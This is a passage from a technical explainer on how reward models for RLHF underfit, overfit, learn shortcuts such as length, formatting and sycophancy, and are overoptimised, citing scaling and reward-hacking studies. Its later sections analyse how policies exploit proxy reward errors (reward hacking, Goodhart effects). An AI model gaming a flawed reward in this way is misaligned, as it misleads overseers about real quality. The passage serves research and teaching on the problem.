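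*WorldPM* (Wang, Lin et al., 2025) extended the range to 15 million comparisons and 72 billion parameters. Its models were trained for a single pass on pairs of answers from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, with user votes as labels. The change in loss on other test sets depended on what the test pairs measured. Where one response was off-topic or contained a planted error, the loss fell steadily with more data at every model size. Where one response had the right answer to a maths, coding or science problem, the smallest model (1.5 billion parameters) did not improve on any test, the 7-billion model improved on some and got worse on harder ones, and the 72-billion model improved on all. Where the labels recorded what people or an AI judge liked, the loss soon levelled off or rose at every model size.

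The team also fine-tuned ordinary reward models on three public preference datasets. Increasing model size from 7 to 72 billion parameters raised accuracy on votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots, by 1.4 to 2.0 points, or about half a point per doubling. On pairs testing exam-style knowledge, the same increase added 7 to 11 points. These results aren't directly comparable with those from 2020, because Stiennon and colleagues tested on data from the same source as their training data. Still, insufficient model size now seems much more likely to explain errors about facts and reasoning than errors about taste.

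Votes on Stack Exchange and Chatbot Arena reflect different preferences, so a reward model could keep learning the first without getting better at predicting the second. The flat curves therefore don't show that reward models have learned all there is to learn about taste. Wang and colleagues suspect a conflict over style, since their models relied less on length as training went on, while some of the test labels favoured long answers. After they adjusted for length and formatting, the largest model did better than the 7-billion-parameter one on most of these tests. More training data still made no difference, which they could not explain.

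The other change since 2020 concerns which comparisons to collect. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on 800,000 pairs from a single forum scored 84.4% on the RewardBench benchmark when the forum was Stack Exchange, 77.0% when it was Reddit and 69.0% when it was Quora. *Skywork-Reward-V2* reports that its own curated mixture outperformed every popular public dataset, and all of them combined. A reward model that stops improving as comparisons are added may therefore need better comparisons rather than more of them.

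Even clean comparisons have steeply diminishing returns. In the simulation by Aouad and colleagues, the highest gold reward that a policy could reach grew roughly as √(log M) as the number of comparisons M rose from 600 to 300,000. For the smallest proxies, log M fits about as well. The proof of an upper bound starts from the fact that M comparisons contain at most 2M different responses, and the labels carry no information about any others. The policy can therefore do no better than pick the best of 2M random draws, and the expected reward of the best draw grows as √(log M) if rewards are normally distributed. If everything learned on one prompt applied to every other prompt, 500 times as many comparisons would raise this bound by only 37%. These gains are in the policy's reward, not in accuracy.

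*Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025) reports that validation loss falls as a power law in model size. But its models are pre-trained to tell the outputs of different policies apart, so the result is weak evidence about reward models trained on human comparisons.

### Preferences that form a cycle

Suppose annotators prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each 70% of the time. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) points out that no set of scores can reproduce these preferences, because if A scores higher than B and B scores higher than C, then A must score higher than C.

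If annotators prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A 70% of the time each, with equally many comparisons per pair, the best Bradley–Terry fit gives all three responses the same score. Starting from equal scores, raising A's score slightly improves the prediction for A against B and worsens the prediction for C against A by the same amount. The same holds for B and C, and because the log loss is convex in the scores, no other scores can do better. The model therefore predicts 50% for every pair and has a loss of 0.693, the same as guessing, while a model that predicted 70% for each pair would have a loss of 0.611. A larger network or more comparisons would not close this gap.

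Accuracy can hide this failure. If tiny differences in score happen to put A above B and B above C, the reward model matches 70% of the labels on two pairs and 30% on the third, or 57% overall. It then looks like a weak but working model, even though its scores contain no real information.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, proposed a general preference model that can represent cycles. It gives each response a list of numbers instead of one score. In the simplest version the list has two entries, and the following quantity takes the place of the score gap:

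$$s(A \succ B) = a_1 b_2 - a_2 b_1$$

Swapping the two responses changes the sign of the formula, as it should. If the second entry is 1 for every response, the formula reduces to a₁ − b₁, the ordinary Bradley–Terry gap. To represent the cycle, the model can place A, B and C at equal distances around a circle of radius 1. Each response then scores sin 120°, or about 0.87, against the next, which the logistic function converts to a 70% probability of being preferred.

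Zhang and colleagues tested the idea on four artificial datasets in which they arranged qualities such as honesty, truthfulness and helpfulness in a circle. The general model predicted every label correctly, while Bradley–Terry models scored between 50.0% and 62.9%. They did no better than chance on only one of the four datasets, although the paper's abstract describes any Bradley–Terry model as no better than a random guess here. A model that gives each response a single score can order at most two of the three pairs in a noiseless cycle correctly, which limits its accuracy to 67%. The test pairs came from the same datasets as the training pairs, so the result shows that the general model can represent cycles but not that real preferences contain many.

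The advantage was smaller on ordinary preference data. The general model's average on RewardBench was 7.4 points higher than Bradley–Terry's when both started from a 2-billion-parameter language model, but only 1.3 points higher (91.9% against 90.6%) when both started from an 8-billion-parameter one. The reported gains are slightly overstated because they use whichever list length scored best on the benchmark itself. If cycles were the main cause of the Bradley–Terry model's errors, a larger network should not have removed most of the difference. The extra outputs probably mostly helped a small model use what it had already learned.

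### Pooling annotators who disagree

Pooling labels from several annotators can create a cycle of preferences even when each annotator ranks the responses consistently. If a third of the annotators rank three responses A, B, C from best to worst, a third rank them B, C, A and a third rank them C, A, B, then two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C and two thirds prefer C to A.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term *hidden context* for anything that affects the labels but is not part of the reward model's input, such as the annotator's identity or the instructions the annotator was following. The paper proves that, with unlimited data and every pair compared equally often, a Bradley–Terry model fitted to pooled labels ranks responses by their *Borda count*, a voting rule that scores each option by its average probability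 of beating the others.

The Borda count can favour a response that loses to another head to head. Suppose that 60% of annotators rank three responses A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. A beats both B and C 60% of the time, so its average win rate is 60%. B beats A only 40% of the time but always beats C, so its average is 70%. The fitted model scores B above A by about 0.3, although most annotators prefer A. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this among the known defects of Borda voting that reward models inherit.

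The fit is poor as well as unfair to the majority. The best Bradley–Terry model of these labels has a loss of 0.56, while a model that predicted each pair's true percentage would have a loss of 0.45, even without the annotator's group as an input. A model that was also given the group could predict every label.

Pooling different users' comparisons sometimes causes no visible misfit. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on university admissions. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about Pell Grants, an American aid programme for students from poor families. If 80% of users vote against this information, a score gap of 1.4 reproduces the vote exactly, and the reward model is at its noise ceiling. The information matters a great deal to the other 20%, but neither the score nor the comparisons reflect this, because each vote counts the same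 however strongly the voter feels. They prove that, with hidden context, no method can always recover average benefit from comparisons alone.

The team also measured the effect of pooling labels on a public dataset from Anthropic, in which some annotators chose the more helpful response and others the less harmful one. A reward model trained only on the helpfulness labels predicted 72.6% of new helpfulness labels correctly. Adding the harmlessness labels reduced this to 68.2%, despite the extra data. Part of the drop may reflect limited capacity, since a strong enough model could often guess from the prompt which instruction the annotator had followed. The team also trained models that predict a range of scores for each response, with a wider range when labels conflict. In one version, differences between responses explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 77%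 for the harmlessness data, but only 53% for the two combined.

The Borda result is only a guide in practice, because its proof assumes that every response has its own freely adjustable score and that comparisons are spread evenly over all pairs. In most preference datasets each response appears once, so no individual responses form a cycle and a flexible model could memorise every label. Conflicts instead arise between kinds of response, such as brief and detailed answers, and the learned scores depend on which kinds the network represents as similar.

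### What early stopping leaves out

Early stopping relies on accidents of the data being rarer than real preferences, but some real preferences are rare too.

Suppose a reward model gives each feature of a response its own weight, starts every weight at zero and trains by plain gradient descent. A real preference, worth a score gap of 1, affects k of the comparisons, while an accidental detail, such as the mention of Newfoundland, appears in only one. If k is 100, the weight for the detail takes about 37 times as long to reach half the preference's correct weight as the weight for the preference does, which leaves plenty of time to stop training in between. If k is 10, it takes just under 4 times as long. If k is 3, the two weights reach that size at almost the same time, so no stopping point captures the preference without the accidental detail.

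A penalty on large weights also makes a reward model underweight rare features. Suppose developers add 0.005 times the square of each weight to the average loss, and two features both have a correct weight of 1. A feature that separates the responses in every comparison ends up with a weight of 0.95, while one that separates them in only 1% of comparisons ends up with 0.18, although it matters just as much when it occurs.

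Too strong a penalty also shrinks every reward gap, which doesn't change accuracy. If the true gaps are 1 and the fitted ones are 0.5, the reward model still agrees with 73% of the labels, but its log loss is 0.609 instead of 0.582 because its predicted probabilities are too close to 50%. Memorising labels has the opposite effect and makes the predictions overconfident.

In experiments by Wang and colleagues on real data, a reward model learned to favour longer answers before it learned when a shorter one was better. Very early in training, it was right on 82% of the pairs where voters had chosen the longer answer and on 57% of those where they had chosen the shorter. Accuracy on the longer-answer pairs then stayed about level, while accuracy on the shorter-answer pairs rose with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. The model never trained on the same comparison twice, so it was not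 memorising. Learning the shorter-answer cases took a very large amount of data, and a reward model that stops after one pass over a much smaller dataset has probably not learned them.

A second pass over the comparisons would train an underfit reward model further on the cases it fits poorly, but also on every wrong label, so it should help most when few labels are wrong.

The choice of benchmark also affects when a reward model seems to have trained enough. Wang and colleagues used their 72-billion-parameter model at different stages of training to select the best of 256 responses. On AlpacaEval, whose AI judge tends to favour long answers, results peaked after 0.6 million comparisons. On Arena Hard, whose judge is instructed to value conciseness, they kept improving until 10 million. A developer using only AlpacaEval would have stopped training while the reward model still relied heavily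 on length.

A flat loss curve also doesn't guarantee that a reward model has finished learning. The same model's training loss dropped suddenly after about 12.6 million comparisons. The researchers think the model had found a better way to represent preferences, but with only one run, the drop could also be due to a peculiarity in the order of the data.

### Why underfitting is easy to miss

Developers usually check for overfitting by looking for a widening gap between performance on training and held-out comparisons. Underfitting is easier to miss because the training and held-out curves stay close together and level off, as they also do when training succeeds.

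A reward model that levels off at a low accuracy may be underfitting, or it may have reached the ceiling set by noise in the labels. In the noisy version of the simulation by Aouad and colleagues, 33.6% of the labels favoured the response with the lower gold score, so the ceiling was about 66%. Someone who saw a reward model level off there, without knowing the gold scores, might train a larger one and gain no accuracy. With human labels, a model that levels off at 66% could instead be ten points below its ceiling, and distinguishing the two cases takes extra evidence, such as repeated labels for the same pairs.

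A reward model can underfit even if it agrees with labellers as often as other people do. Stiennon and colleagues asked labellers to make small improvements to summaries, then checked whether their 6.7-billion-parameter reward model preferred the improved versions. It did 82.8% of the time, close to the 84.1% for a separate group of people. But when the improvement shortened the summary, the model preferred it only 62.6% of the time, compared with 76.4% for people.

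## Why can a reward model pass a held-out test and still be wrong?

A single accuracy figure can hide a systematic error, such as the bias against shorter summaries in the reward model of Stiennon and colleagues. Developers usually hold out a random share of the comparisons, so the held-out pairs come from the same prompts, annotators and policy as the training pairs. The test exposes memorised labels, because the quirks of individual training pairs don't recur in the held-out pairs. But a model with a bias that runs through the whole dataset does equally well on both sets, so the test can't expose that bias.

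### How a shortcut passes the test

A *shortcut feature* is a surface property of a response that predicts the labels but isn't what people want from the response. *DynaCF* (2026) lists length, formatting, confident wording and template-like phrases as common examples.

Suppose annotators care only about quality, the better answer in every pair has a true score 2 points higher, and it is also longer in 80% of pairs. The better answer wins 88% of comparisons, so 88% is the highest expected accuracy a reward model can reach. A reward model that scores only length agrees with 73% of the labels on both training and held-out pairs. Its log loss is lowest when it scores the longer answer about 1 point higher. If the policy then learns to pad its answers until the longer one is better in only 20% of pairs, the same reward model agrees with 27% of new labels.

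This reward model gives quality too little weight and length too much because it fails to measure quality. Length predicts the labels only because it stands in for that missing quality measurement. If the model could also measure quality, the best weight for length would be zero. Because the model does no worse on fresh comparisons from the same source than on its training data, it is underfitted in the strict sense, although people often describe it as overfitted to length. Stopping training earlier would not help it learn about quality.

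A better fit removes the shortcut only if the annotators don't favour the shortcut itself. If they prefer longer answers for their length, the labels record that preference, and a reward model at the noise ceiling reproduces it. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) reports an example in which the annotator was Gemma, a Google language model. Gemma compared responses under a written constitution that explicitly discourages sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear. A reward model that adds up weighted rubric scores was then fitted to Gemma's choices, and its weight on sycophancy was positive. Nothing in those labels would have led a more flexible model to correct this.

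### Length

Singhal and colleagues (2023) studied answer length as a shortcut in reward models, using three datasets with different sources of labels: people judging answers to general questions (WebGPT), votes on technical answers (Stack), and a language model prompted to write one good and one bad reply (RLCD). Reinforcement learning made answers longer on all three, and on WebGPT the average rose from 100 tokens to 230.

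To measure how much of the reward gain came from length, the researchers sorted responses by length into groups 20 tokens wide and compared the policies before and after training within each group. Any gain that remained could not be due to length.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the longer response won | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Reward model's accuracy | 61.5% | 70% | 80% |
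| Correlation of reward with length, same prompt | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Share of reward gain explained by length | 98% | 47% | 73% |

The 98% figure for WebGPT is less reliable because the trained policy's answers were so much longer that few groups contained answers from both policies. With a stronger KL penalty, which kept the average at 120 tokens, length still explained 85% of the gain. On Stack, many answers were already close to the length limit before training, so length could contribute less to the gain. The method also counts any benefit from the extra information a longer answer may contain as an effect of length, because it can't separate that information from padding.

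The researchers then replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded answers for being close to a target length. An AI judge preferred the resulting policies' answers to the starting policy's 56%, 59% and 64% of the time on the three datasets, against 58%, 58% and 63% for policies trained on the real reward models. Any preference the judge had for length can't fully explain these results, because picking the longest of eight answers from the starting policy won only 48% of the time on WebGPT and 52% on RLCD, even though those answers were longer than the formula-trained policies' answers. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty led the policy to lengthen its answers with description rather than repetition.

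The reward models had underfitted most of their training pairs, and when they scored two responses far apart, they nearly always gave the longer one the higher score. This was usually true both in the pairs they got right and in the pairs they got wrong. Some of this reliance on length may be overfitting in the strict sense. If longer responses win 55.7% of the time, length alone justifies a score gap of only 0.23, and a model that learns a much larger gap from a few easy pairs will have a higher log loss on new pairs.

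The researchers dropped comparisons until longer and shorter responses won equally often, with mixed results. On WebGPT the reward model's accuracy fell to 52.6%, so it had learned almost nothing apart from length, although the smaller dataset may also have contributed to the drop. On RLCD the correlation with length hardly moved, from 0.67 to 0.62. On Stack the correlation disappeared while accuracy stayed at 61.9%. The resulting policy wrote much shorter answers, and the judge preferred them to the ordinary policy's answers 57% of the time. The Stack labels evidently contained information about quality that the original reward model had partly failed to learn, relying on length instead.

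These were 7-billion-parameter models on small datasets, and developers have since tried hard to remove length bias. *One Bias After Another* (2026) still measured a length bias of 0.37, as a rank correlation, in a reward model trained to have none, and the paper's own correction raised it to 0.44. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) collects evidence that balancing the data and giving length a separate output in the model both weakened the link between length and reward, but also lowered overall accuracy. On prompts where annotators wanted the longer answer, the failure rate more than doubled. The paper also argues that when length no longer earns a policy more reward, training will reinforce other shortcuts that the reward model still favours, most likely sycophancy and expressed confidence.

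### Format and agreement with the user

By 2025, format looked like a stronger shortcut than length. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) tested reward models and AI judges on responses that isolated one surface feature at a time. The models favoured the structured response 89.5% of the time and the wordier one 60.1%.

People often like lists and headings too, so a reward model's preference for structure is not necessarily an error. Comparing the models with people gives stronger evidence. Across the features in the study, which also included vagueness and jargon, the average correlation was +0.36 with the preferences of trained models and −0.12 with those of people. On average, then, people slightly disliked what the models rewarded. The paper's description of the features as nearly three times as predictive of the models' preferences as of people's understates the problem, because it leaves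 out the difference in sign. The researchers looked for the source in the training data of widely used reward models and found imbalances between preferred and rejected responses that a model could learn.

Agreement with the user is easier to study in a controlled way because researchers can add it to the data. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025) describes a dataset in which the phrase "Yes, you are right." tended to accompany correct answers. An ordinary reward model trained on this dataset would pass any held-out test drawn from the same dataset. When the researchers broke the link between agreement and correctness to varying degrees, the model's worst-case accuracy was 47%, compared with 49% for a model that assigned random scores.

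The damage can extend to responses without the inserted phrase. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) added the same phrase to a share of the responses in a public dataset, for example 40%. On natural examples, the standard Bradley–Terry model was generally the least accurate of the methods compared, especially when the share was high. Presumably a model that can lower its loss by relying on the phrase learns less from everything else. The shortcut in both experiments is much cleaner than any in ordinary preference data, so they demonstrate the mechanism but not the usual size of its effect.

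### When the policy leaves the region that annotators judged

A reward model can also fail when the labels contain no shortcut. In *The Alignment Ceiling*, Lambert and Calandra point out that developers train the model on a fixed set of comparisons and select it by its agreement with a held-out part of that set. This agreement usually peaks at 60–75%. The developers then use the model to score responses from a policy that changes with every update. Zhao attributes overoptimisation to this distribution shift.

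For example, suppose the quality of an answer rises with length up to 200 words and then falls symmetrically, but the reward model can only add or subtract a fixed amount per word. The starting policy writes 90% of its answers at lengths spread evenly below 200 words, and 10% between 200 and 400. The reward model that best fits these answers gives longer ones higher scores and orders 90% of pairs correctly. Optimisation then moves the policy until 90% of its answers are above 200 words. The unchanged reward model now orders only 10% of pairs of the policy's answers correctly.

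*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows that more comparisons of the same kind would not solve this. As data from the starting policy accumulate, the fitted parameters approach those with the lowest log loss on that policy's pairs. Policy optimisation requires the parameters with the lowest loss on the current policy's pairs, which are generally different. The estimate is therefore *inconsistent*, meaning it does not converge to the right answer even with unlimited data. The error carries over to the gradient that updates the policy.

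The argument assumes that the reward model cannot represent human preferences exactly. If it could, the same parameters would be best for both policies. In the example, a reward model able to bend its line at 200 words would learn the correct curve from the starting policy's answers, given enough of them. Inconsistency is therefore a consequence of underfitting, even though developers' tests may not reveal the underfitting. When data is limited, even a model that could represent preferences exactly can be wrong about the kinds of answers the starting policy rarely produces, because it has few comparisons of them to learn from.

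### Reweighting the old comparisons

Collecting fresh comparisons from the current policy would correct the mismatch, but it costs time and money. Ackermann and colleagues propose to reuse the old ones with *importance weighting*, which multiplies each comparison's loss by how much more likely the new policy is to produce that pair than the starting policy was:

$$w = \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(y_1 \mid x)\;\pi_{\text{new}}(y_2 \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y_1 \mid x)\;\pi_{\text{start}}(y_2 \mid x)}$$

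The annotator's label doesn't appear in the formula for the weights because the chance that an annotator prefers one response in a given pair is the same whichever policy wrote the responses, and therefore cancels. The expected weighted loss on the old comparisons then equals the ordinary loss on pairs from the new policy, so no new labels are needed.

In the example, a pair of long answers gets a weight of 81, a mixed pair 1 and a pair of short answers 1/81. The reweighted fit gives longer answers lower scores and orders 90% of the new policy's pairs correctly. But pairs of long answers make up only 1% of the data and now carry 81% of the weight, so a few wrong labels among them could spoil the fit. The error bound that Ackermann and colleagues prove grows in proportion to the largest weight. If the bound shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons, as is typical, a largest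 weight of 81 requires about 6,600 times as many comparisons as no reweighting to give the same bound. Reweighting also cannot supply information about kinds of response missing from the old data.

Their clearest demonstration is a toy problem with a two-dimensional action instead of text and a reward model with only four hidden units. Under ordinary training, the true reward rose at first and then fell. When the reward model was refitted to the weighted data every 200,000 samples, the policy came close to the optimum in three rounds.

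For language models, the team used the gold-model simulation of Gao and colleagues, in which an 8-billion-parameter reward model labelled about 278,000 pairs without noise. They trained the policy on 100,000 samples and refitted the reward model with weights, for three rounds in total. The figures are the share of prompts on which the gold model preferred the policy's response to a reference response.

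| Task and policy | Ordinary reinforcement learning | Corrected, three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 62.9% | 73.6% |
| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 80.5% | 89.6% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 47.3% | 75.4% |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 64.9% | 79.8% |
| Chat, Pythia 1B | 21.3% | 24.5% |
| Chat, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 66.1% | 69.5% |

The method wins in every row, and it also won when GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, supplied the labels and judged the results (70.4% against 57.0%). Refitting increased the running time by only about a fifth. It is much less clear that the importance weights caused the improvement.

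One reason for doubt is that the weights in the language experiments are almost equal. Ratios of probabilities for whole texts are so extreme that Ackermann and colleagues cap each weight at 10 and then raise it to the power 0.001, which makes the largest possible weight 1.002. Even if every token in a pair of 106-token answers had become half as likely, the pair would have a weight of 0.86. The correction therefore works almost entirely by giving slightly less weight to pairs that the new policy would no longer write, and the consistency argument no longer strictly applies. Raising the exponent to as much as 0.03 produced no clear trend in the results.

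The procedure also changes the KL penalty, which after each round measures distance from the latest policy instead of the original one. This lets the policy move further. In a test with one random seed, ordinary training reached 59.6%, the new penalty without refitting reached 67.5%, and the full method reached 71.7%. About two thirds of the improvement came from the penalty. The remaining 4.2 points are hard to distinguish from chance, because ordinary training scored 64.4% in another of the paper's single-seed experiments. None of the reported variants refits the reward model without weights, so some of those points could come from switching to a second reward model with different errors. The theory convincingly explains why distribution shift matters, but the experiments are weak evidence that reweighting corrects it in language models.

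A reward can stay accurate even when the policy's responses shift during training. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter policy using a language model as the judge, with the judge's probabilities calibrated against known answers. The researchers checked the reward against an answer key for all 25,600 responses that the policy produced in a run. The average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the policy's true accuracy for all 100 training steps, so the policy did not raise its reward by finding responses that the judge overrated. But the run was short, the questions had definite answers, and the judge had not learned its scores from pairwise comparisons. A reward model trained on people's preferences has fewer known answers to calibrate against.

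### Different preferences and different wording

Prompts, as well as responses, can differ from those in the training data. Most preference data contain general requests, where one answer is better for nearly everyone, but users often want a particular kind of answer. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) introduces a benchmark that tests whether reward models account for such preferences. Language models wrote four responses to each of 1,097 tasks, differing in formality, conciseness, technicality, objectivity and structure. They also wrote a prompt to suit each response, and two paraphrases of every prompt. In one task about armed robbery, a prompt asks for a precise definition for legal documents and another asks for an explanation for teenagers at a safety workshop. The terse, formal response suits only the first of these prompts.

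A reward model that ignored what the prompt asked for would rank the four responses in the same order every time. It would get 50% of pairs right and pick the best of four 25% of the time. Zhou and Li tested 24 configurations, including conventional reward models, language models prompted to act as judges, and policies trained by direct preference optimisation. The table shows a selection of these. Consistency is the share of cases in which the ranking was the same for all three wordings of a prompt.

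| Configuration | Pairs correct | Best of four correct | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 8B (reward model) | 69.97% | 49.16% | 57.95% |
| Qwen3, 235B (judge that ranks all four) | 69.77% | 49.27% | 16.34% |
| Tulu 3, 8B (reward model) | 62.68% | 39.26% | 60.36% |
| Two policies trained by direct preference optimisation, 7B and 8B | 54.48–55.38% | 29.91–31.07% | 55.87–58.76% |

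The first two rows show the highest scores for pairs and for best of four, respectively. The winning reward model belongs to the same family as the one that topped Malik and colleagues' list on a conventional benchmark, yet it chose the wrong response about half the time. A larger judge, with 235 billion parameters, was no more accurate and changed its ranking in most cases when the wording changed.

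High consistency is not necessarily a good sign, because a model that ignored the requested style would be perfectly consistent. This may partly explain why the two policies trained by direct preference optimisation are about as consistent as the Skywork reward model, even though their accuracy is much closer to chance.

Not all of the missing 30 points on pairs are the reward models' errors. A language model wrote each prompt to suit one particular response, which counts as the correct answer. Other models and some human checks filtered the items, but a few prompts probably suit two responses equally well. Zhou and Li trained no policies, so we don't know how far these mistakes would carry over into a policy's behaviour. But their results show that a reward model can do well on comparisons with one generally accepted winner and still be unreliable when the right answer depends on who is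 asking.

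## How does an overfitted reward model harm the policy?

A reward model that has memorised mislabelled comparisons gives accidental bonuses and penalties, such as extra points for mentioning Newfoundland. These errors mostly cancel over a random sample of responses, so held-out accuracy may drop only a little. But optimisation moves the policy towards the responses with the highest scores, and a response is more likely to have a very high score if the error is in its favour.

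### How optimisation selects errors

Suppose that the true rewards of a policy's responses to a prompt follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and that the reward model adds an independent error with the same distribution to each. The resulting proxy rewards have a variance of 2, or a standard deviation of about 1.41. The highest of 1,000 draws from a normal distribution is on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so best-of-1,000 sampling selects a response with a proxy reward of about 4.6. On average, half of that score is error, so the response's true reward is only about 2.3.

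Gao and colleagues prove the general rule. If the true reward and the error are independent, normal and centred on zero, a response with proxy reward c has an expected true reward of

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{true} \mid \text{proxy} = c] = c \cdot \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{true})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{true}) + \mathrm{Var}(\text{error})}$$

With an error variance of 3, the gold reward accounts for only a quarter of the variance in the proxy reward. Selecting the sample with the highest proxy reward out of 1,000 then gives a proxy reward of about 6.5 and a gold reward of about 1.6.

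| Error variance | Accuracy on noise-free comparisons | Proxy reward, best of 1,000 | Gold reward, best of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| 1 | 75% | 4.6 | 2.3 |
| 3 | 67% | 6.5 | 1.6 |

The least accurate reward model produces the highest proxy reward. If overfitting raised the error variance from 1 to 3, a developer watching the proxy reward would see it rise while the selected responses got worse. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares this to the *winner's curse* in auctions, where the highest bidder tends to have overestimated the item's value.

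But with independent normal errors, as in this example, the gold reward is a fixed fraction of the proxy reward. However large the error variance, more optimisation therefore always raises the gold reward, though by less than it raises the proxy reward.

### When more optimisation makes responses worse

A few large errors have a very different effect. Suppose the reward model gives every response its true reward, except for one in 1,000, which it scores +10 instead of −3.

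| n | Chance that the samples include a bad response | Proxy reward | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.6% | 1.9 | 1.7 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 3.2 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 7.5 | −0.7 |

The gold reward peaks when n is around 70. Before that, each additional sample is more likely to improve the best good response than to introduce a bad one. After that, the gains among good responses have slowed, while the chance of drawing a bad one keeps growing. By n = 1,000, the policy does worse than it would with a single random response. Such rare errors would barely change held-out accuracy.

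Overfitting can cause errors like this. In the three-option example, one lucky comparison raises a bad response's score without limit. A reward model that hasn't memorised any of its training data can also make such errors if that data contains too few responses of some kind.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that a KL penalty can fail when the reward model's errors are *heavy-tailed*, meaning that their probability falls more slowly than exponentially with their size. Errors whose probability falls at least exponentially are *light-tailed*. If the probability of an error larger than t is 1/t³, the starting policy produces a response with an error above one million with probability 10⁻¹⁸. A new policy that produces such a response once in 100,000 times gains at least 10 points of average proxy reward, with a KL divergence of only about 0.0003. With normal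 errors of variance 1, which are light-tailed, raising the average error by 10 points would require a KL divergence of at least 50.

"Catastrophic Goodhart" proves that when the proxy reward is heavy-tailed, some policies reach an arbitrarily high proxy reward with almost no KL divergence from the base model and almost no change in true reward. If the proxy's errors are instead light-tailed and independent of the true reward, and the true reward has no upper limit, the optimal policy's true reward grows without limit as the KL penalty weakens.

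Real reward models seem to be light-tailed. In two open models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, scores on ordinary generated text were roughly normally distributed. A search also found token sequences that the larger model overrated, but a policy that produced the best of these 1% of the time would gain less than 0.03 points of reward, at a KL divergence of more than 13. The search covered a tiny part of the possible sequences, and light-tailed scores are only indirect evidence of light-tailed errors.

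Gao and colleagues nevertheless observed the gold reward falling. Kwa and colleagues think this happens because errors in real reward models depend on the true reward. In one of their examples, the error has a standard deviation of 2 for mediocre responses (true reward between −1 and 1) and is zero for all others. It averages zero at every level of true reward, so the reward model is unbiased. Yet the expected true reward falls from about 0.9 at a proxy score of 2 to about 0.45 at a score of 3 and about 0.3 at a score of 4. Excellent responses are so rare that most of the very high scores belong to mediocre responses with large positive errors.

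Khalaf and colleagues offer a proof that, for best-of-n and some similar methods, the expected true reward changes direction at most once as optimisation increases. It may rise steadily, fall steadily, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. They state the theorem for any bounded, non-negative true reward, which is too general. Suppose the true reward rises from 0 to 0.99 as a response's proxy rank rises to the 99th percentile, and is 0 above that, except for the top one in 100,000 responses, where it is 1. The expected true reward is 0.49 at n = 1, 0.81 at n = 10, 0.01 at n = 1,000 and almost exactly 1 at n = 1,000,000, so it changes direction twice. A single peak is still likely if the proxy is reliable up to some rank and unreliable above it, which is what developers assume when they tune n by looking for a peak.

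### Overoptimisation without overfitting

The experiments by Gao and colleagues show the rise and fall in trained reward models. In the main experiments, they optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against proxies trained on 90,000 noise-free comparisons from their gold model, once with best-of-n and once with PPO. Two formulas described the gold reward R well, with d standing for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy:

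$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here α describes how fast the gold reward rises at first, and β how strongly the proxy's errors reduce it later. Their values differ between the two methods. Setting the derivatives to zero gives a peak at d = α/(2β) for best-of-n and at d = e^(α/β − 1) for reinforcement learning. Best-of-n has lost all its gains at four times the KL divergence at its peak, and reinforcement learning at about 7.4 times.

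The researchers found these formulas by trial and error, but the one for best-of-n, which they chose using data up to n = 1,000, correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it must be wrong close to the starting policy. They found no satisfactory formula for the proxy reward.

For best-of-n, both coefficients changed smoothly with the proxy's parameter count, roughly logarithmically. For reinforcement learning, a single value of α fitted proxies of every size, while β fell as they grew. A larger reward model therefore delayed and weakened the decline under reinforcement learning, but didn't speed up the early gains.

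Gao and colleagues link the coefficients to different kinds of error. Independent noise explains why the gold reward initially rises more slowly than the proxy reward, as in the example with normal errors. They attribute most of the decline to the proxy's less reliable scores on responses unlike those it was trained on. This reading of the curves is plausible, but the experiments don't measure the two kinds of error separately.

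One riddle from these experiments shows what the selected errors look like. The policy was asked what is full of holes but still holds water, and a proxy with 12 million parameters ranked its answers. Among the first ten samples, "A sponge" ranked highest, with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. Among 100 samples, the top answer was about a tornado stirring up sharp debris, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. At n = 30,000 the top answer was a pothole, whose gold score of 0.55 is higher than the sponge's. The gold score for a single prompt can therefore fall and then rise as n grows, and the smooth curves appear only after averaging over many prompts.

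The amount of data also mattered, though its effect was less regular than that of proxy size. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size performed close to chance, and optimising against them achieved very little. Above that number, more data raised the gold reward and reduced overoptimisation. The researchers trained for four epochs on 2,000 comparisons to check whether the small datasets had given the proxies too few training steps.

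| Training | Validation log loss |
|---|---|
| 2,000 comparisons, one epoch | 0.686 |
| 2,000 comparisons, four epochs | 0.684 |
| 8,000 comparisons, one epoch | 0.655 |

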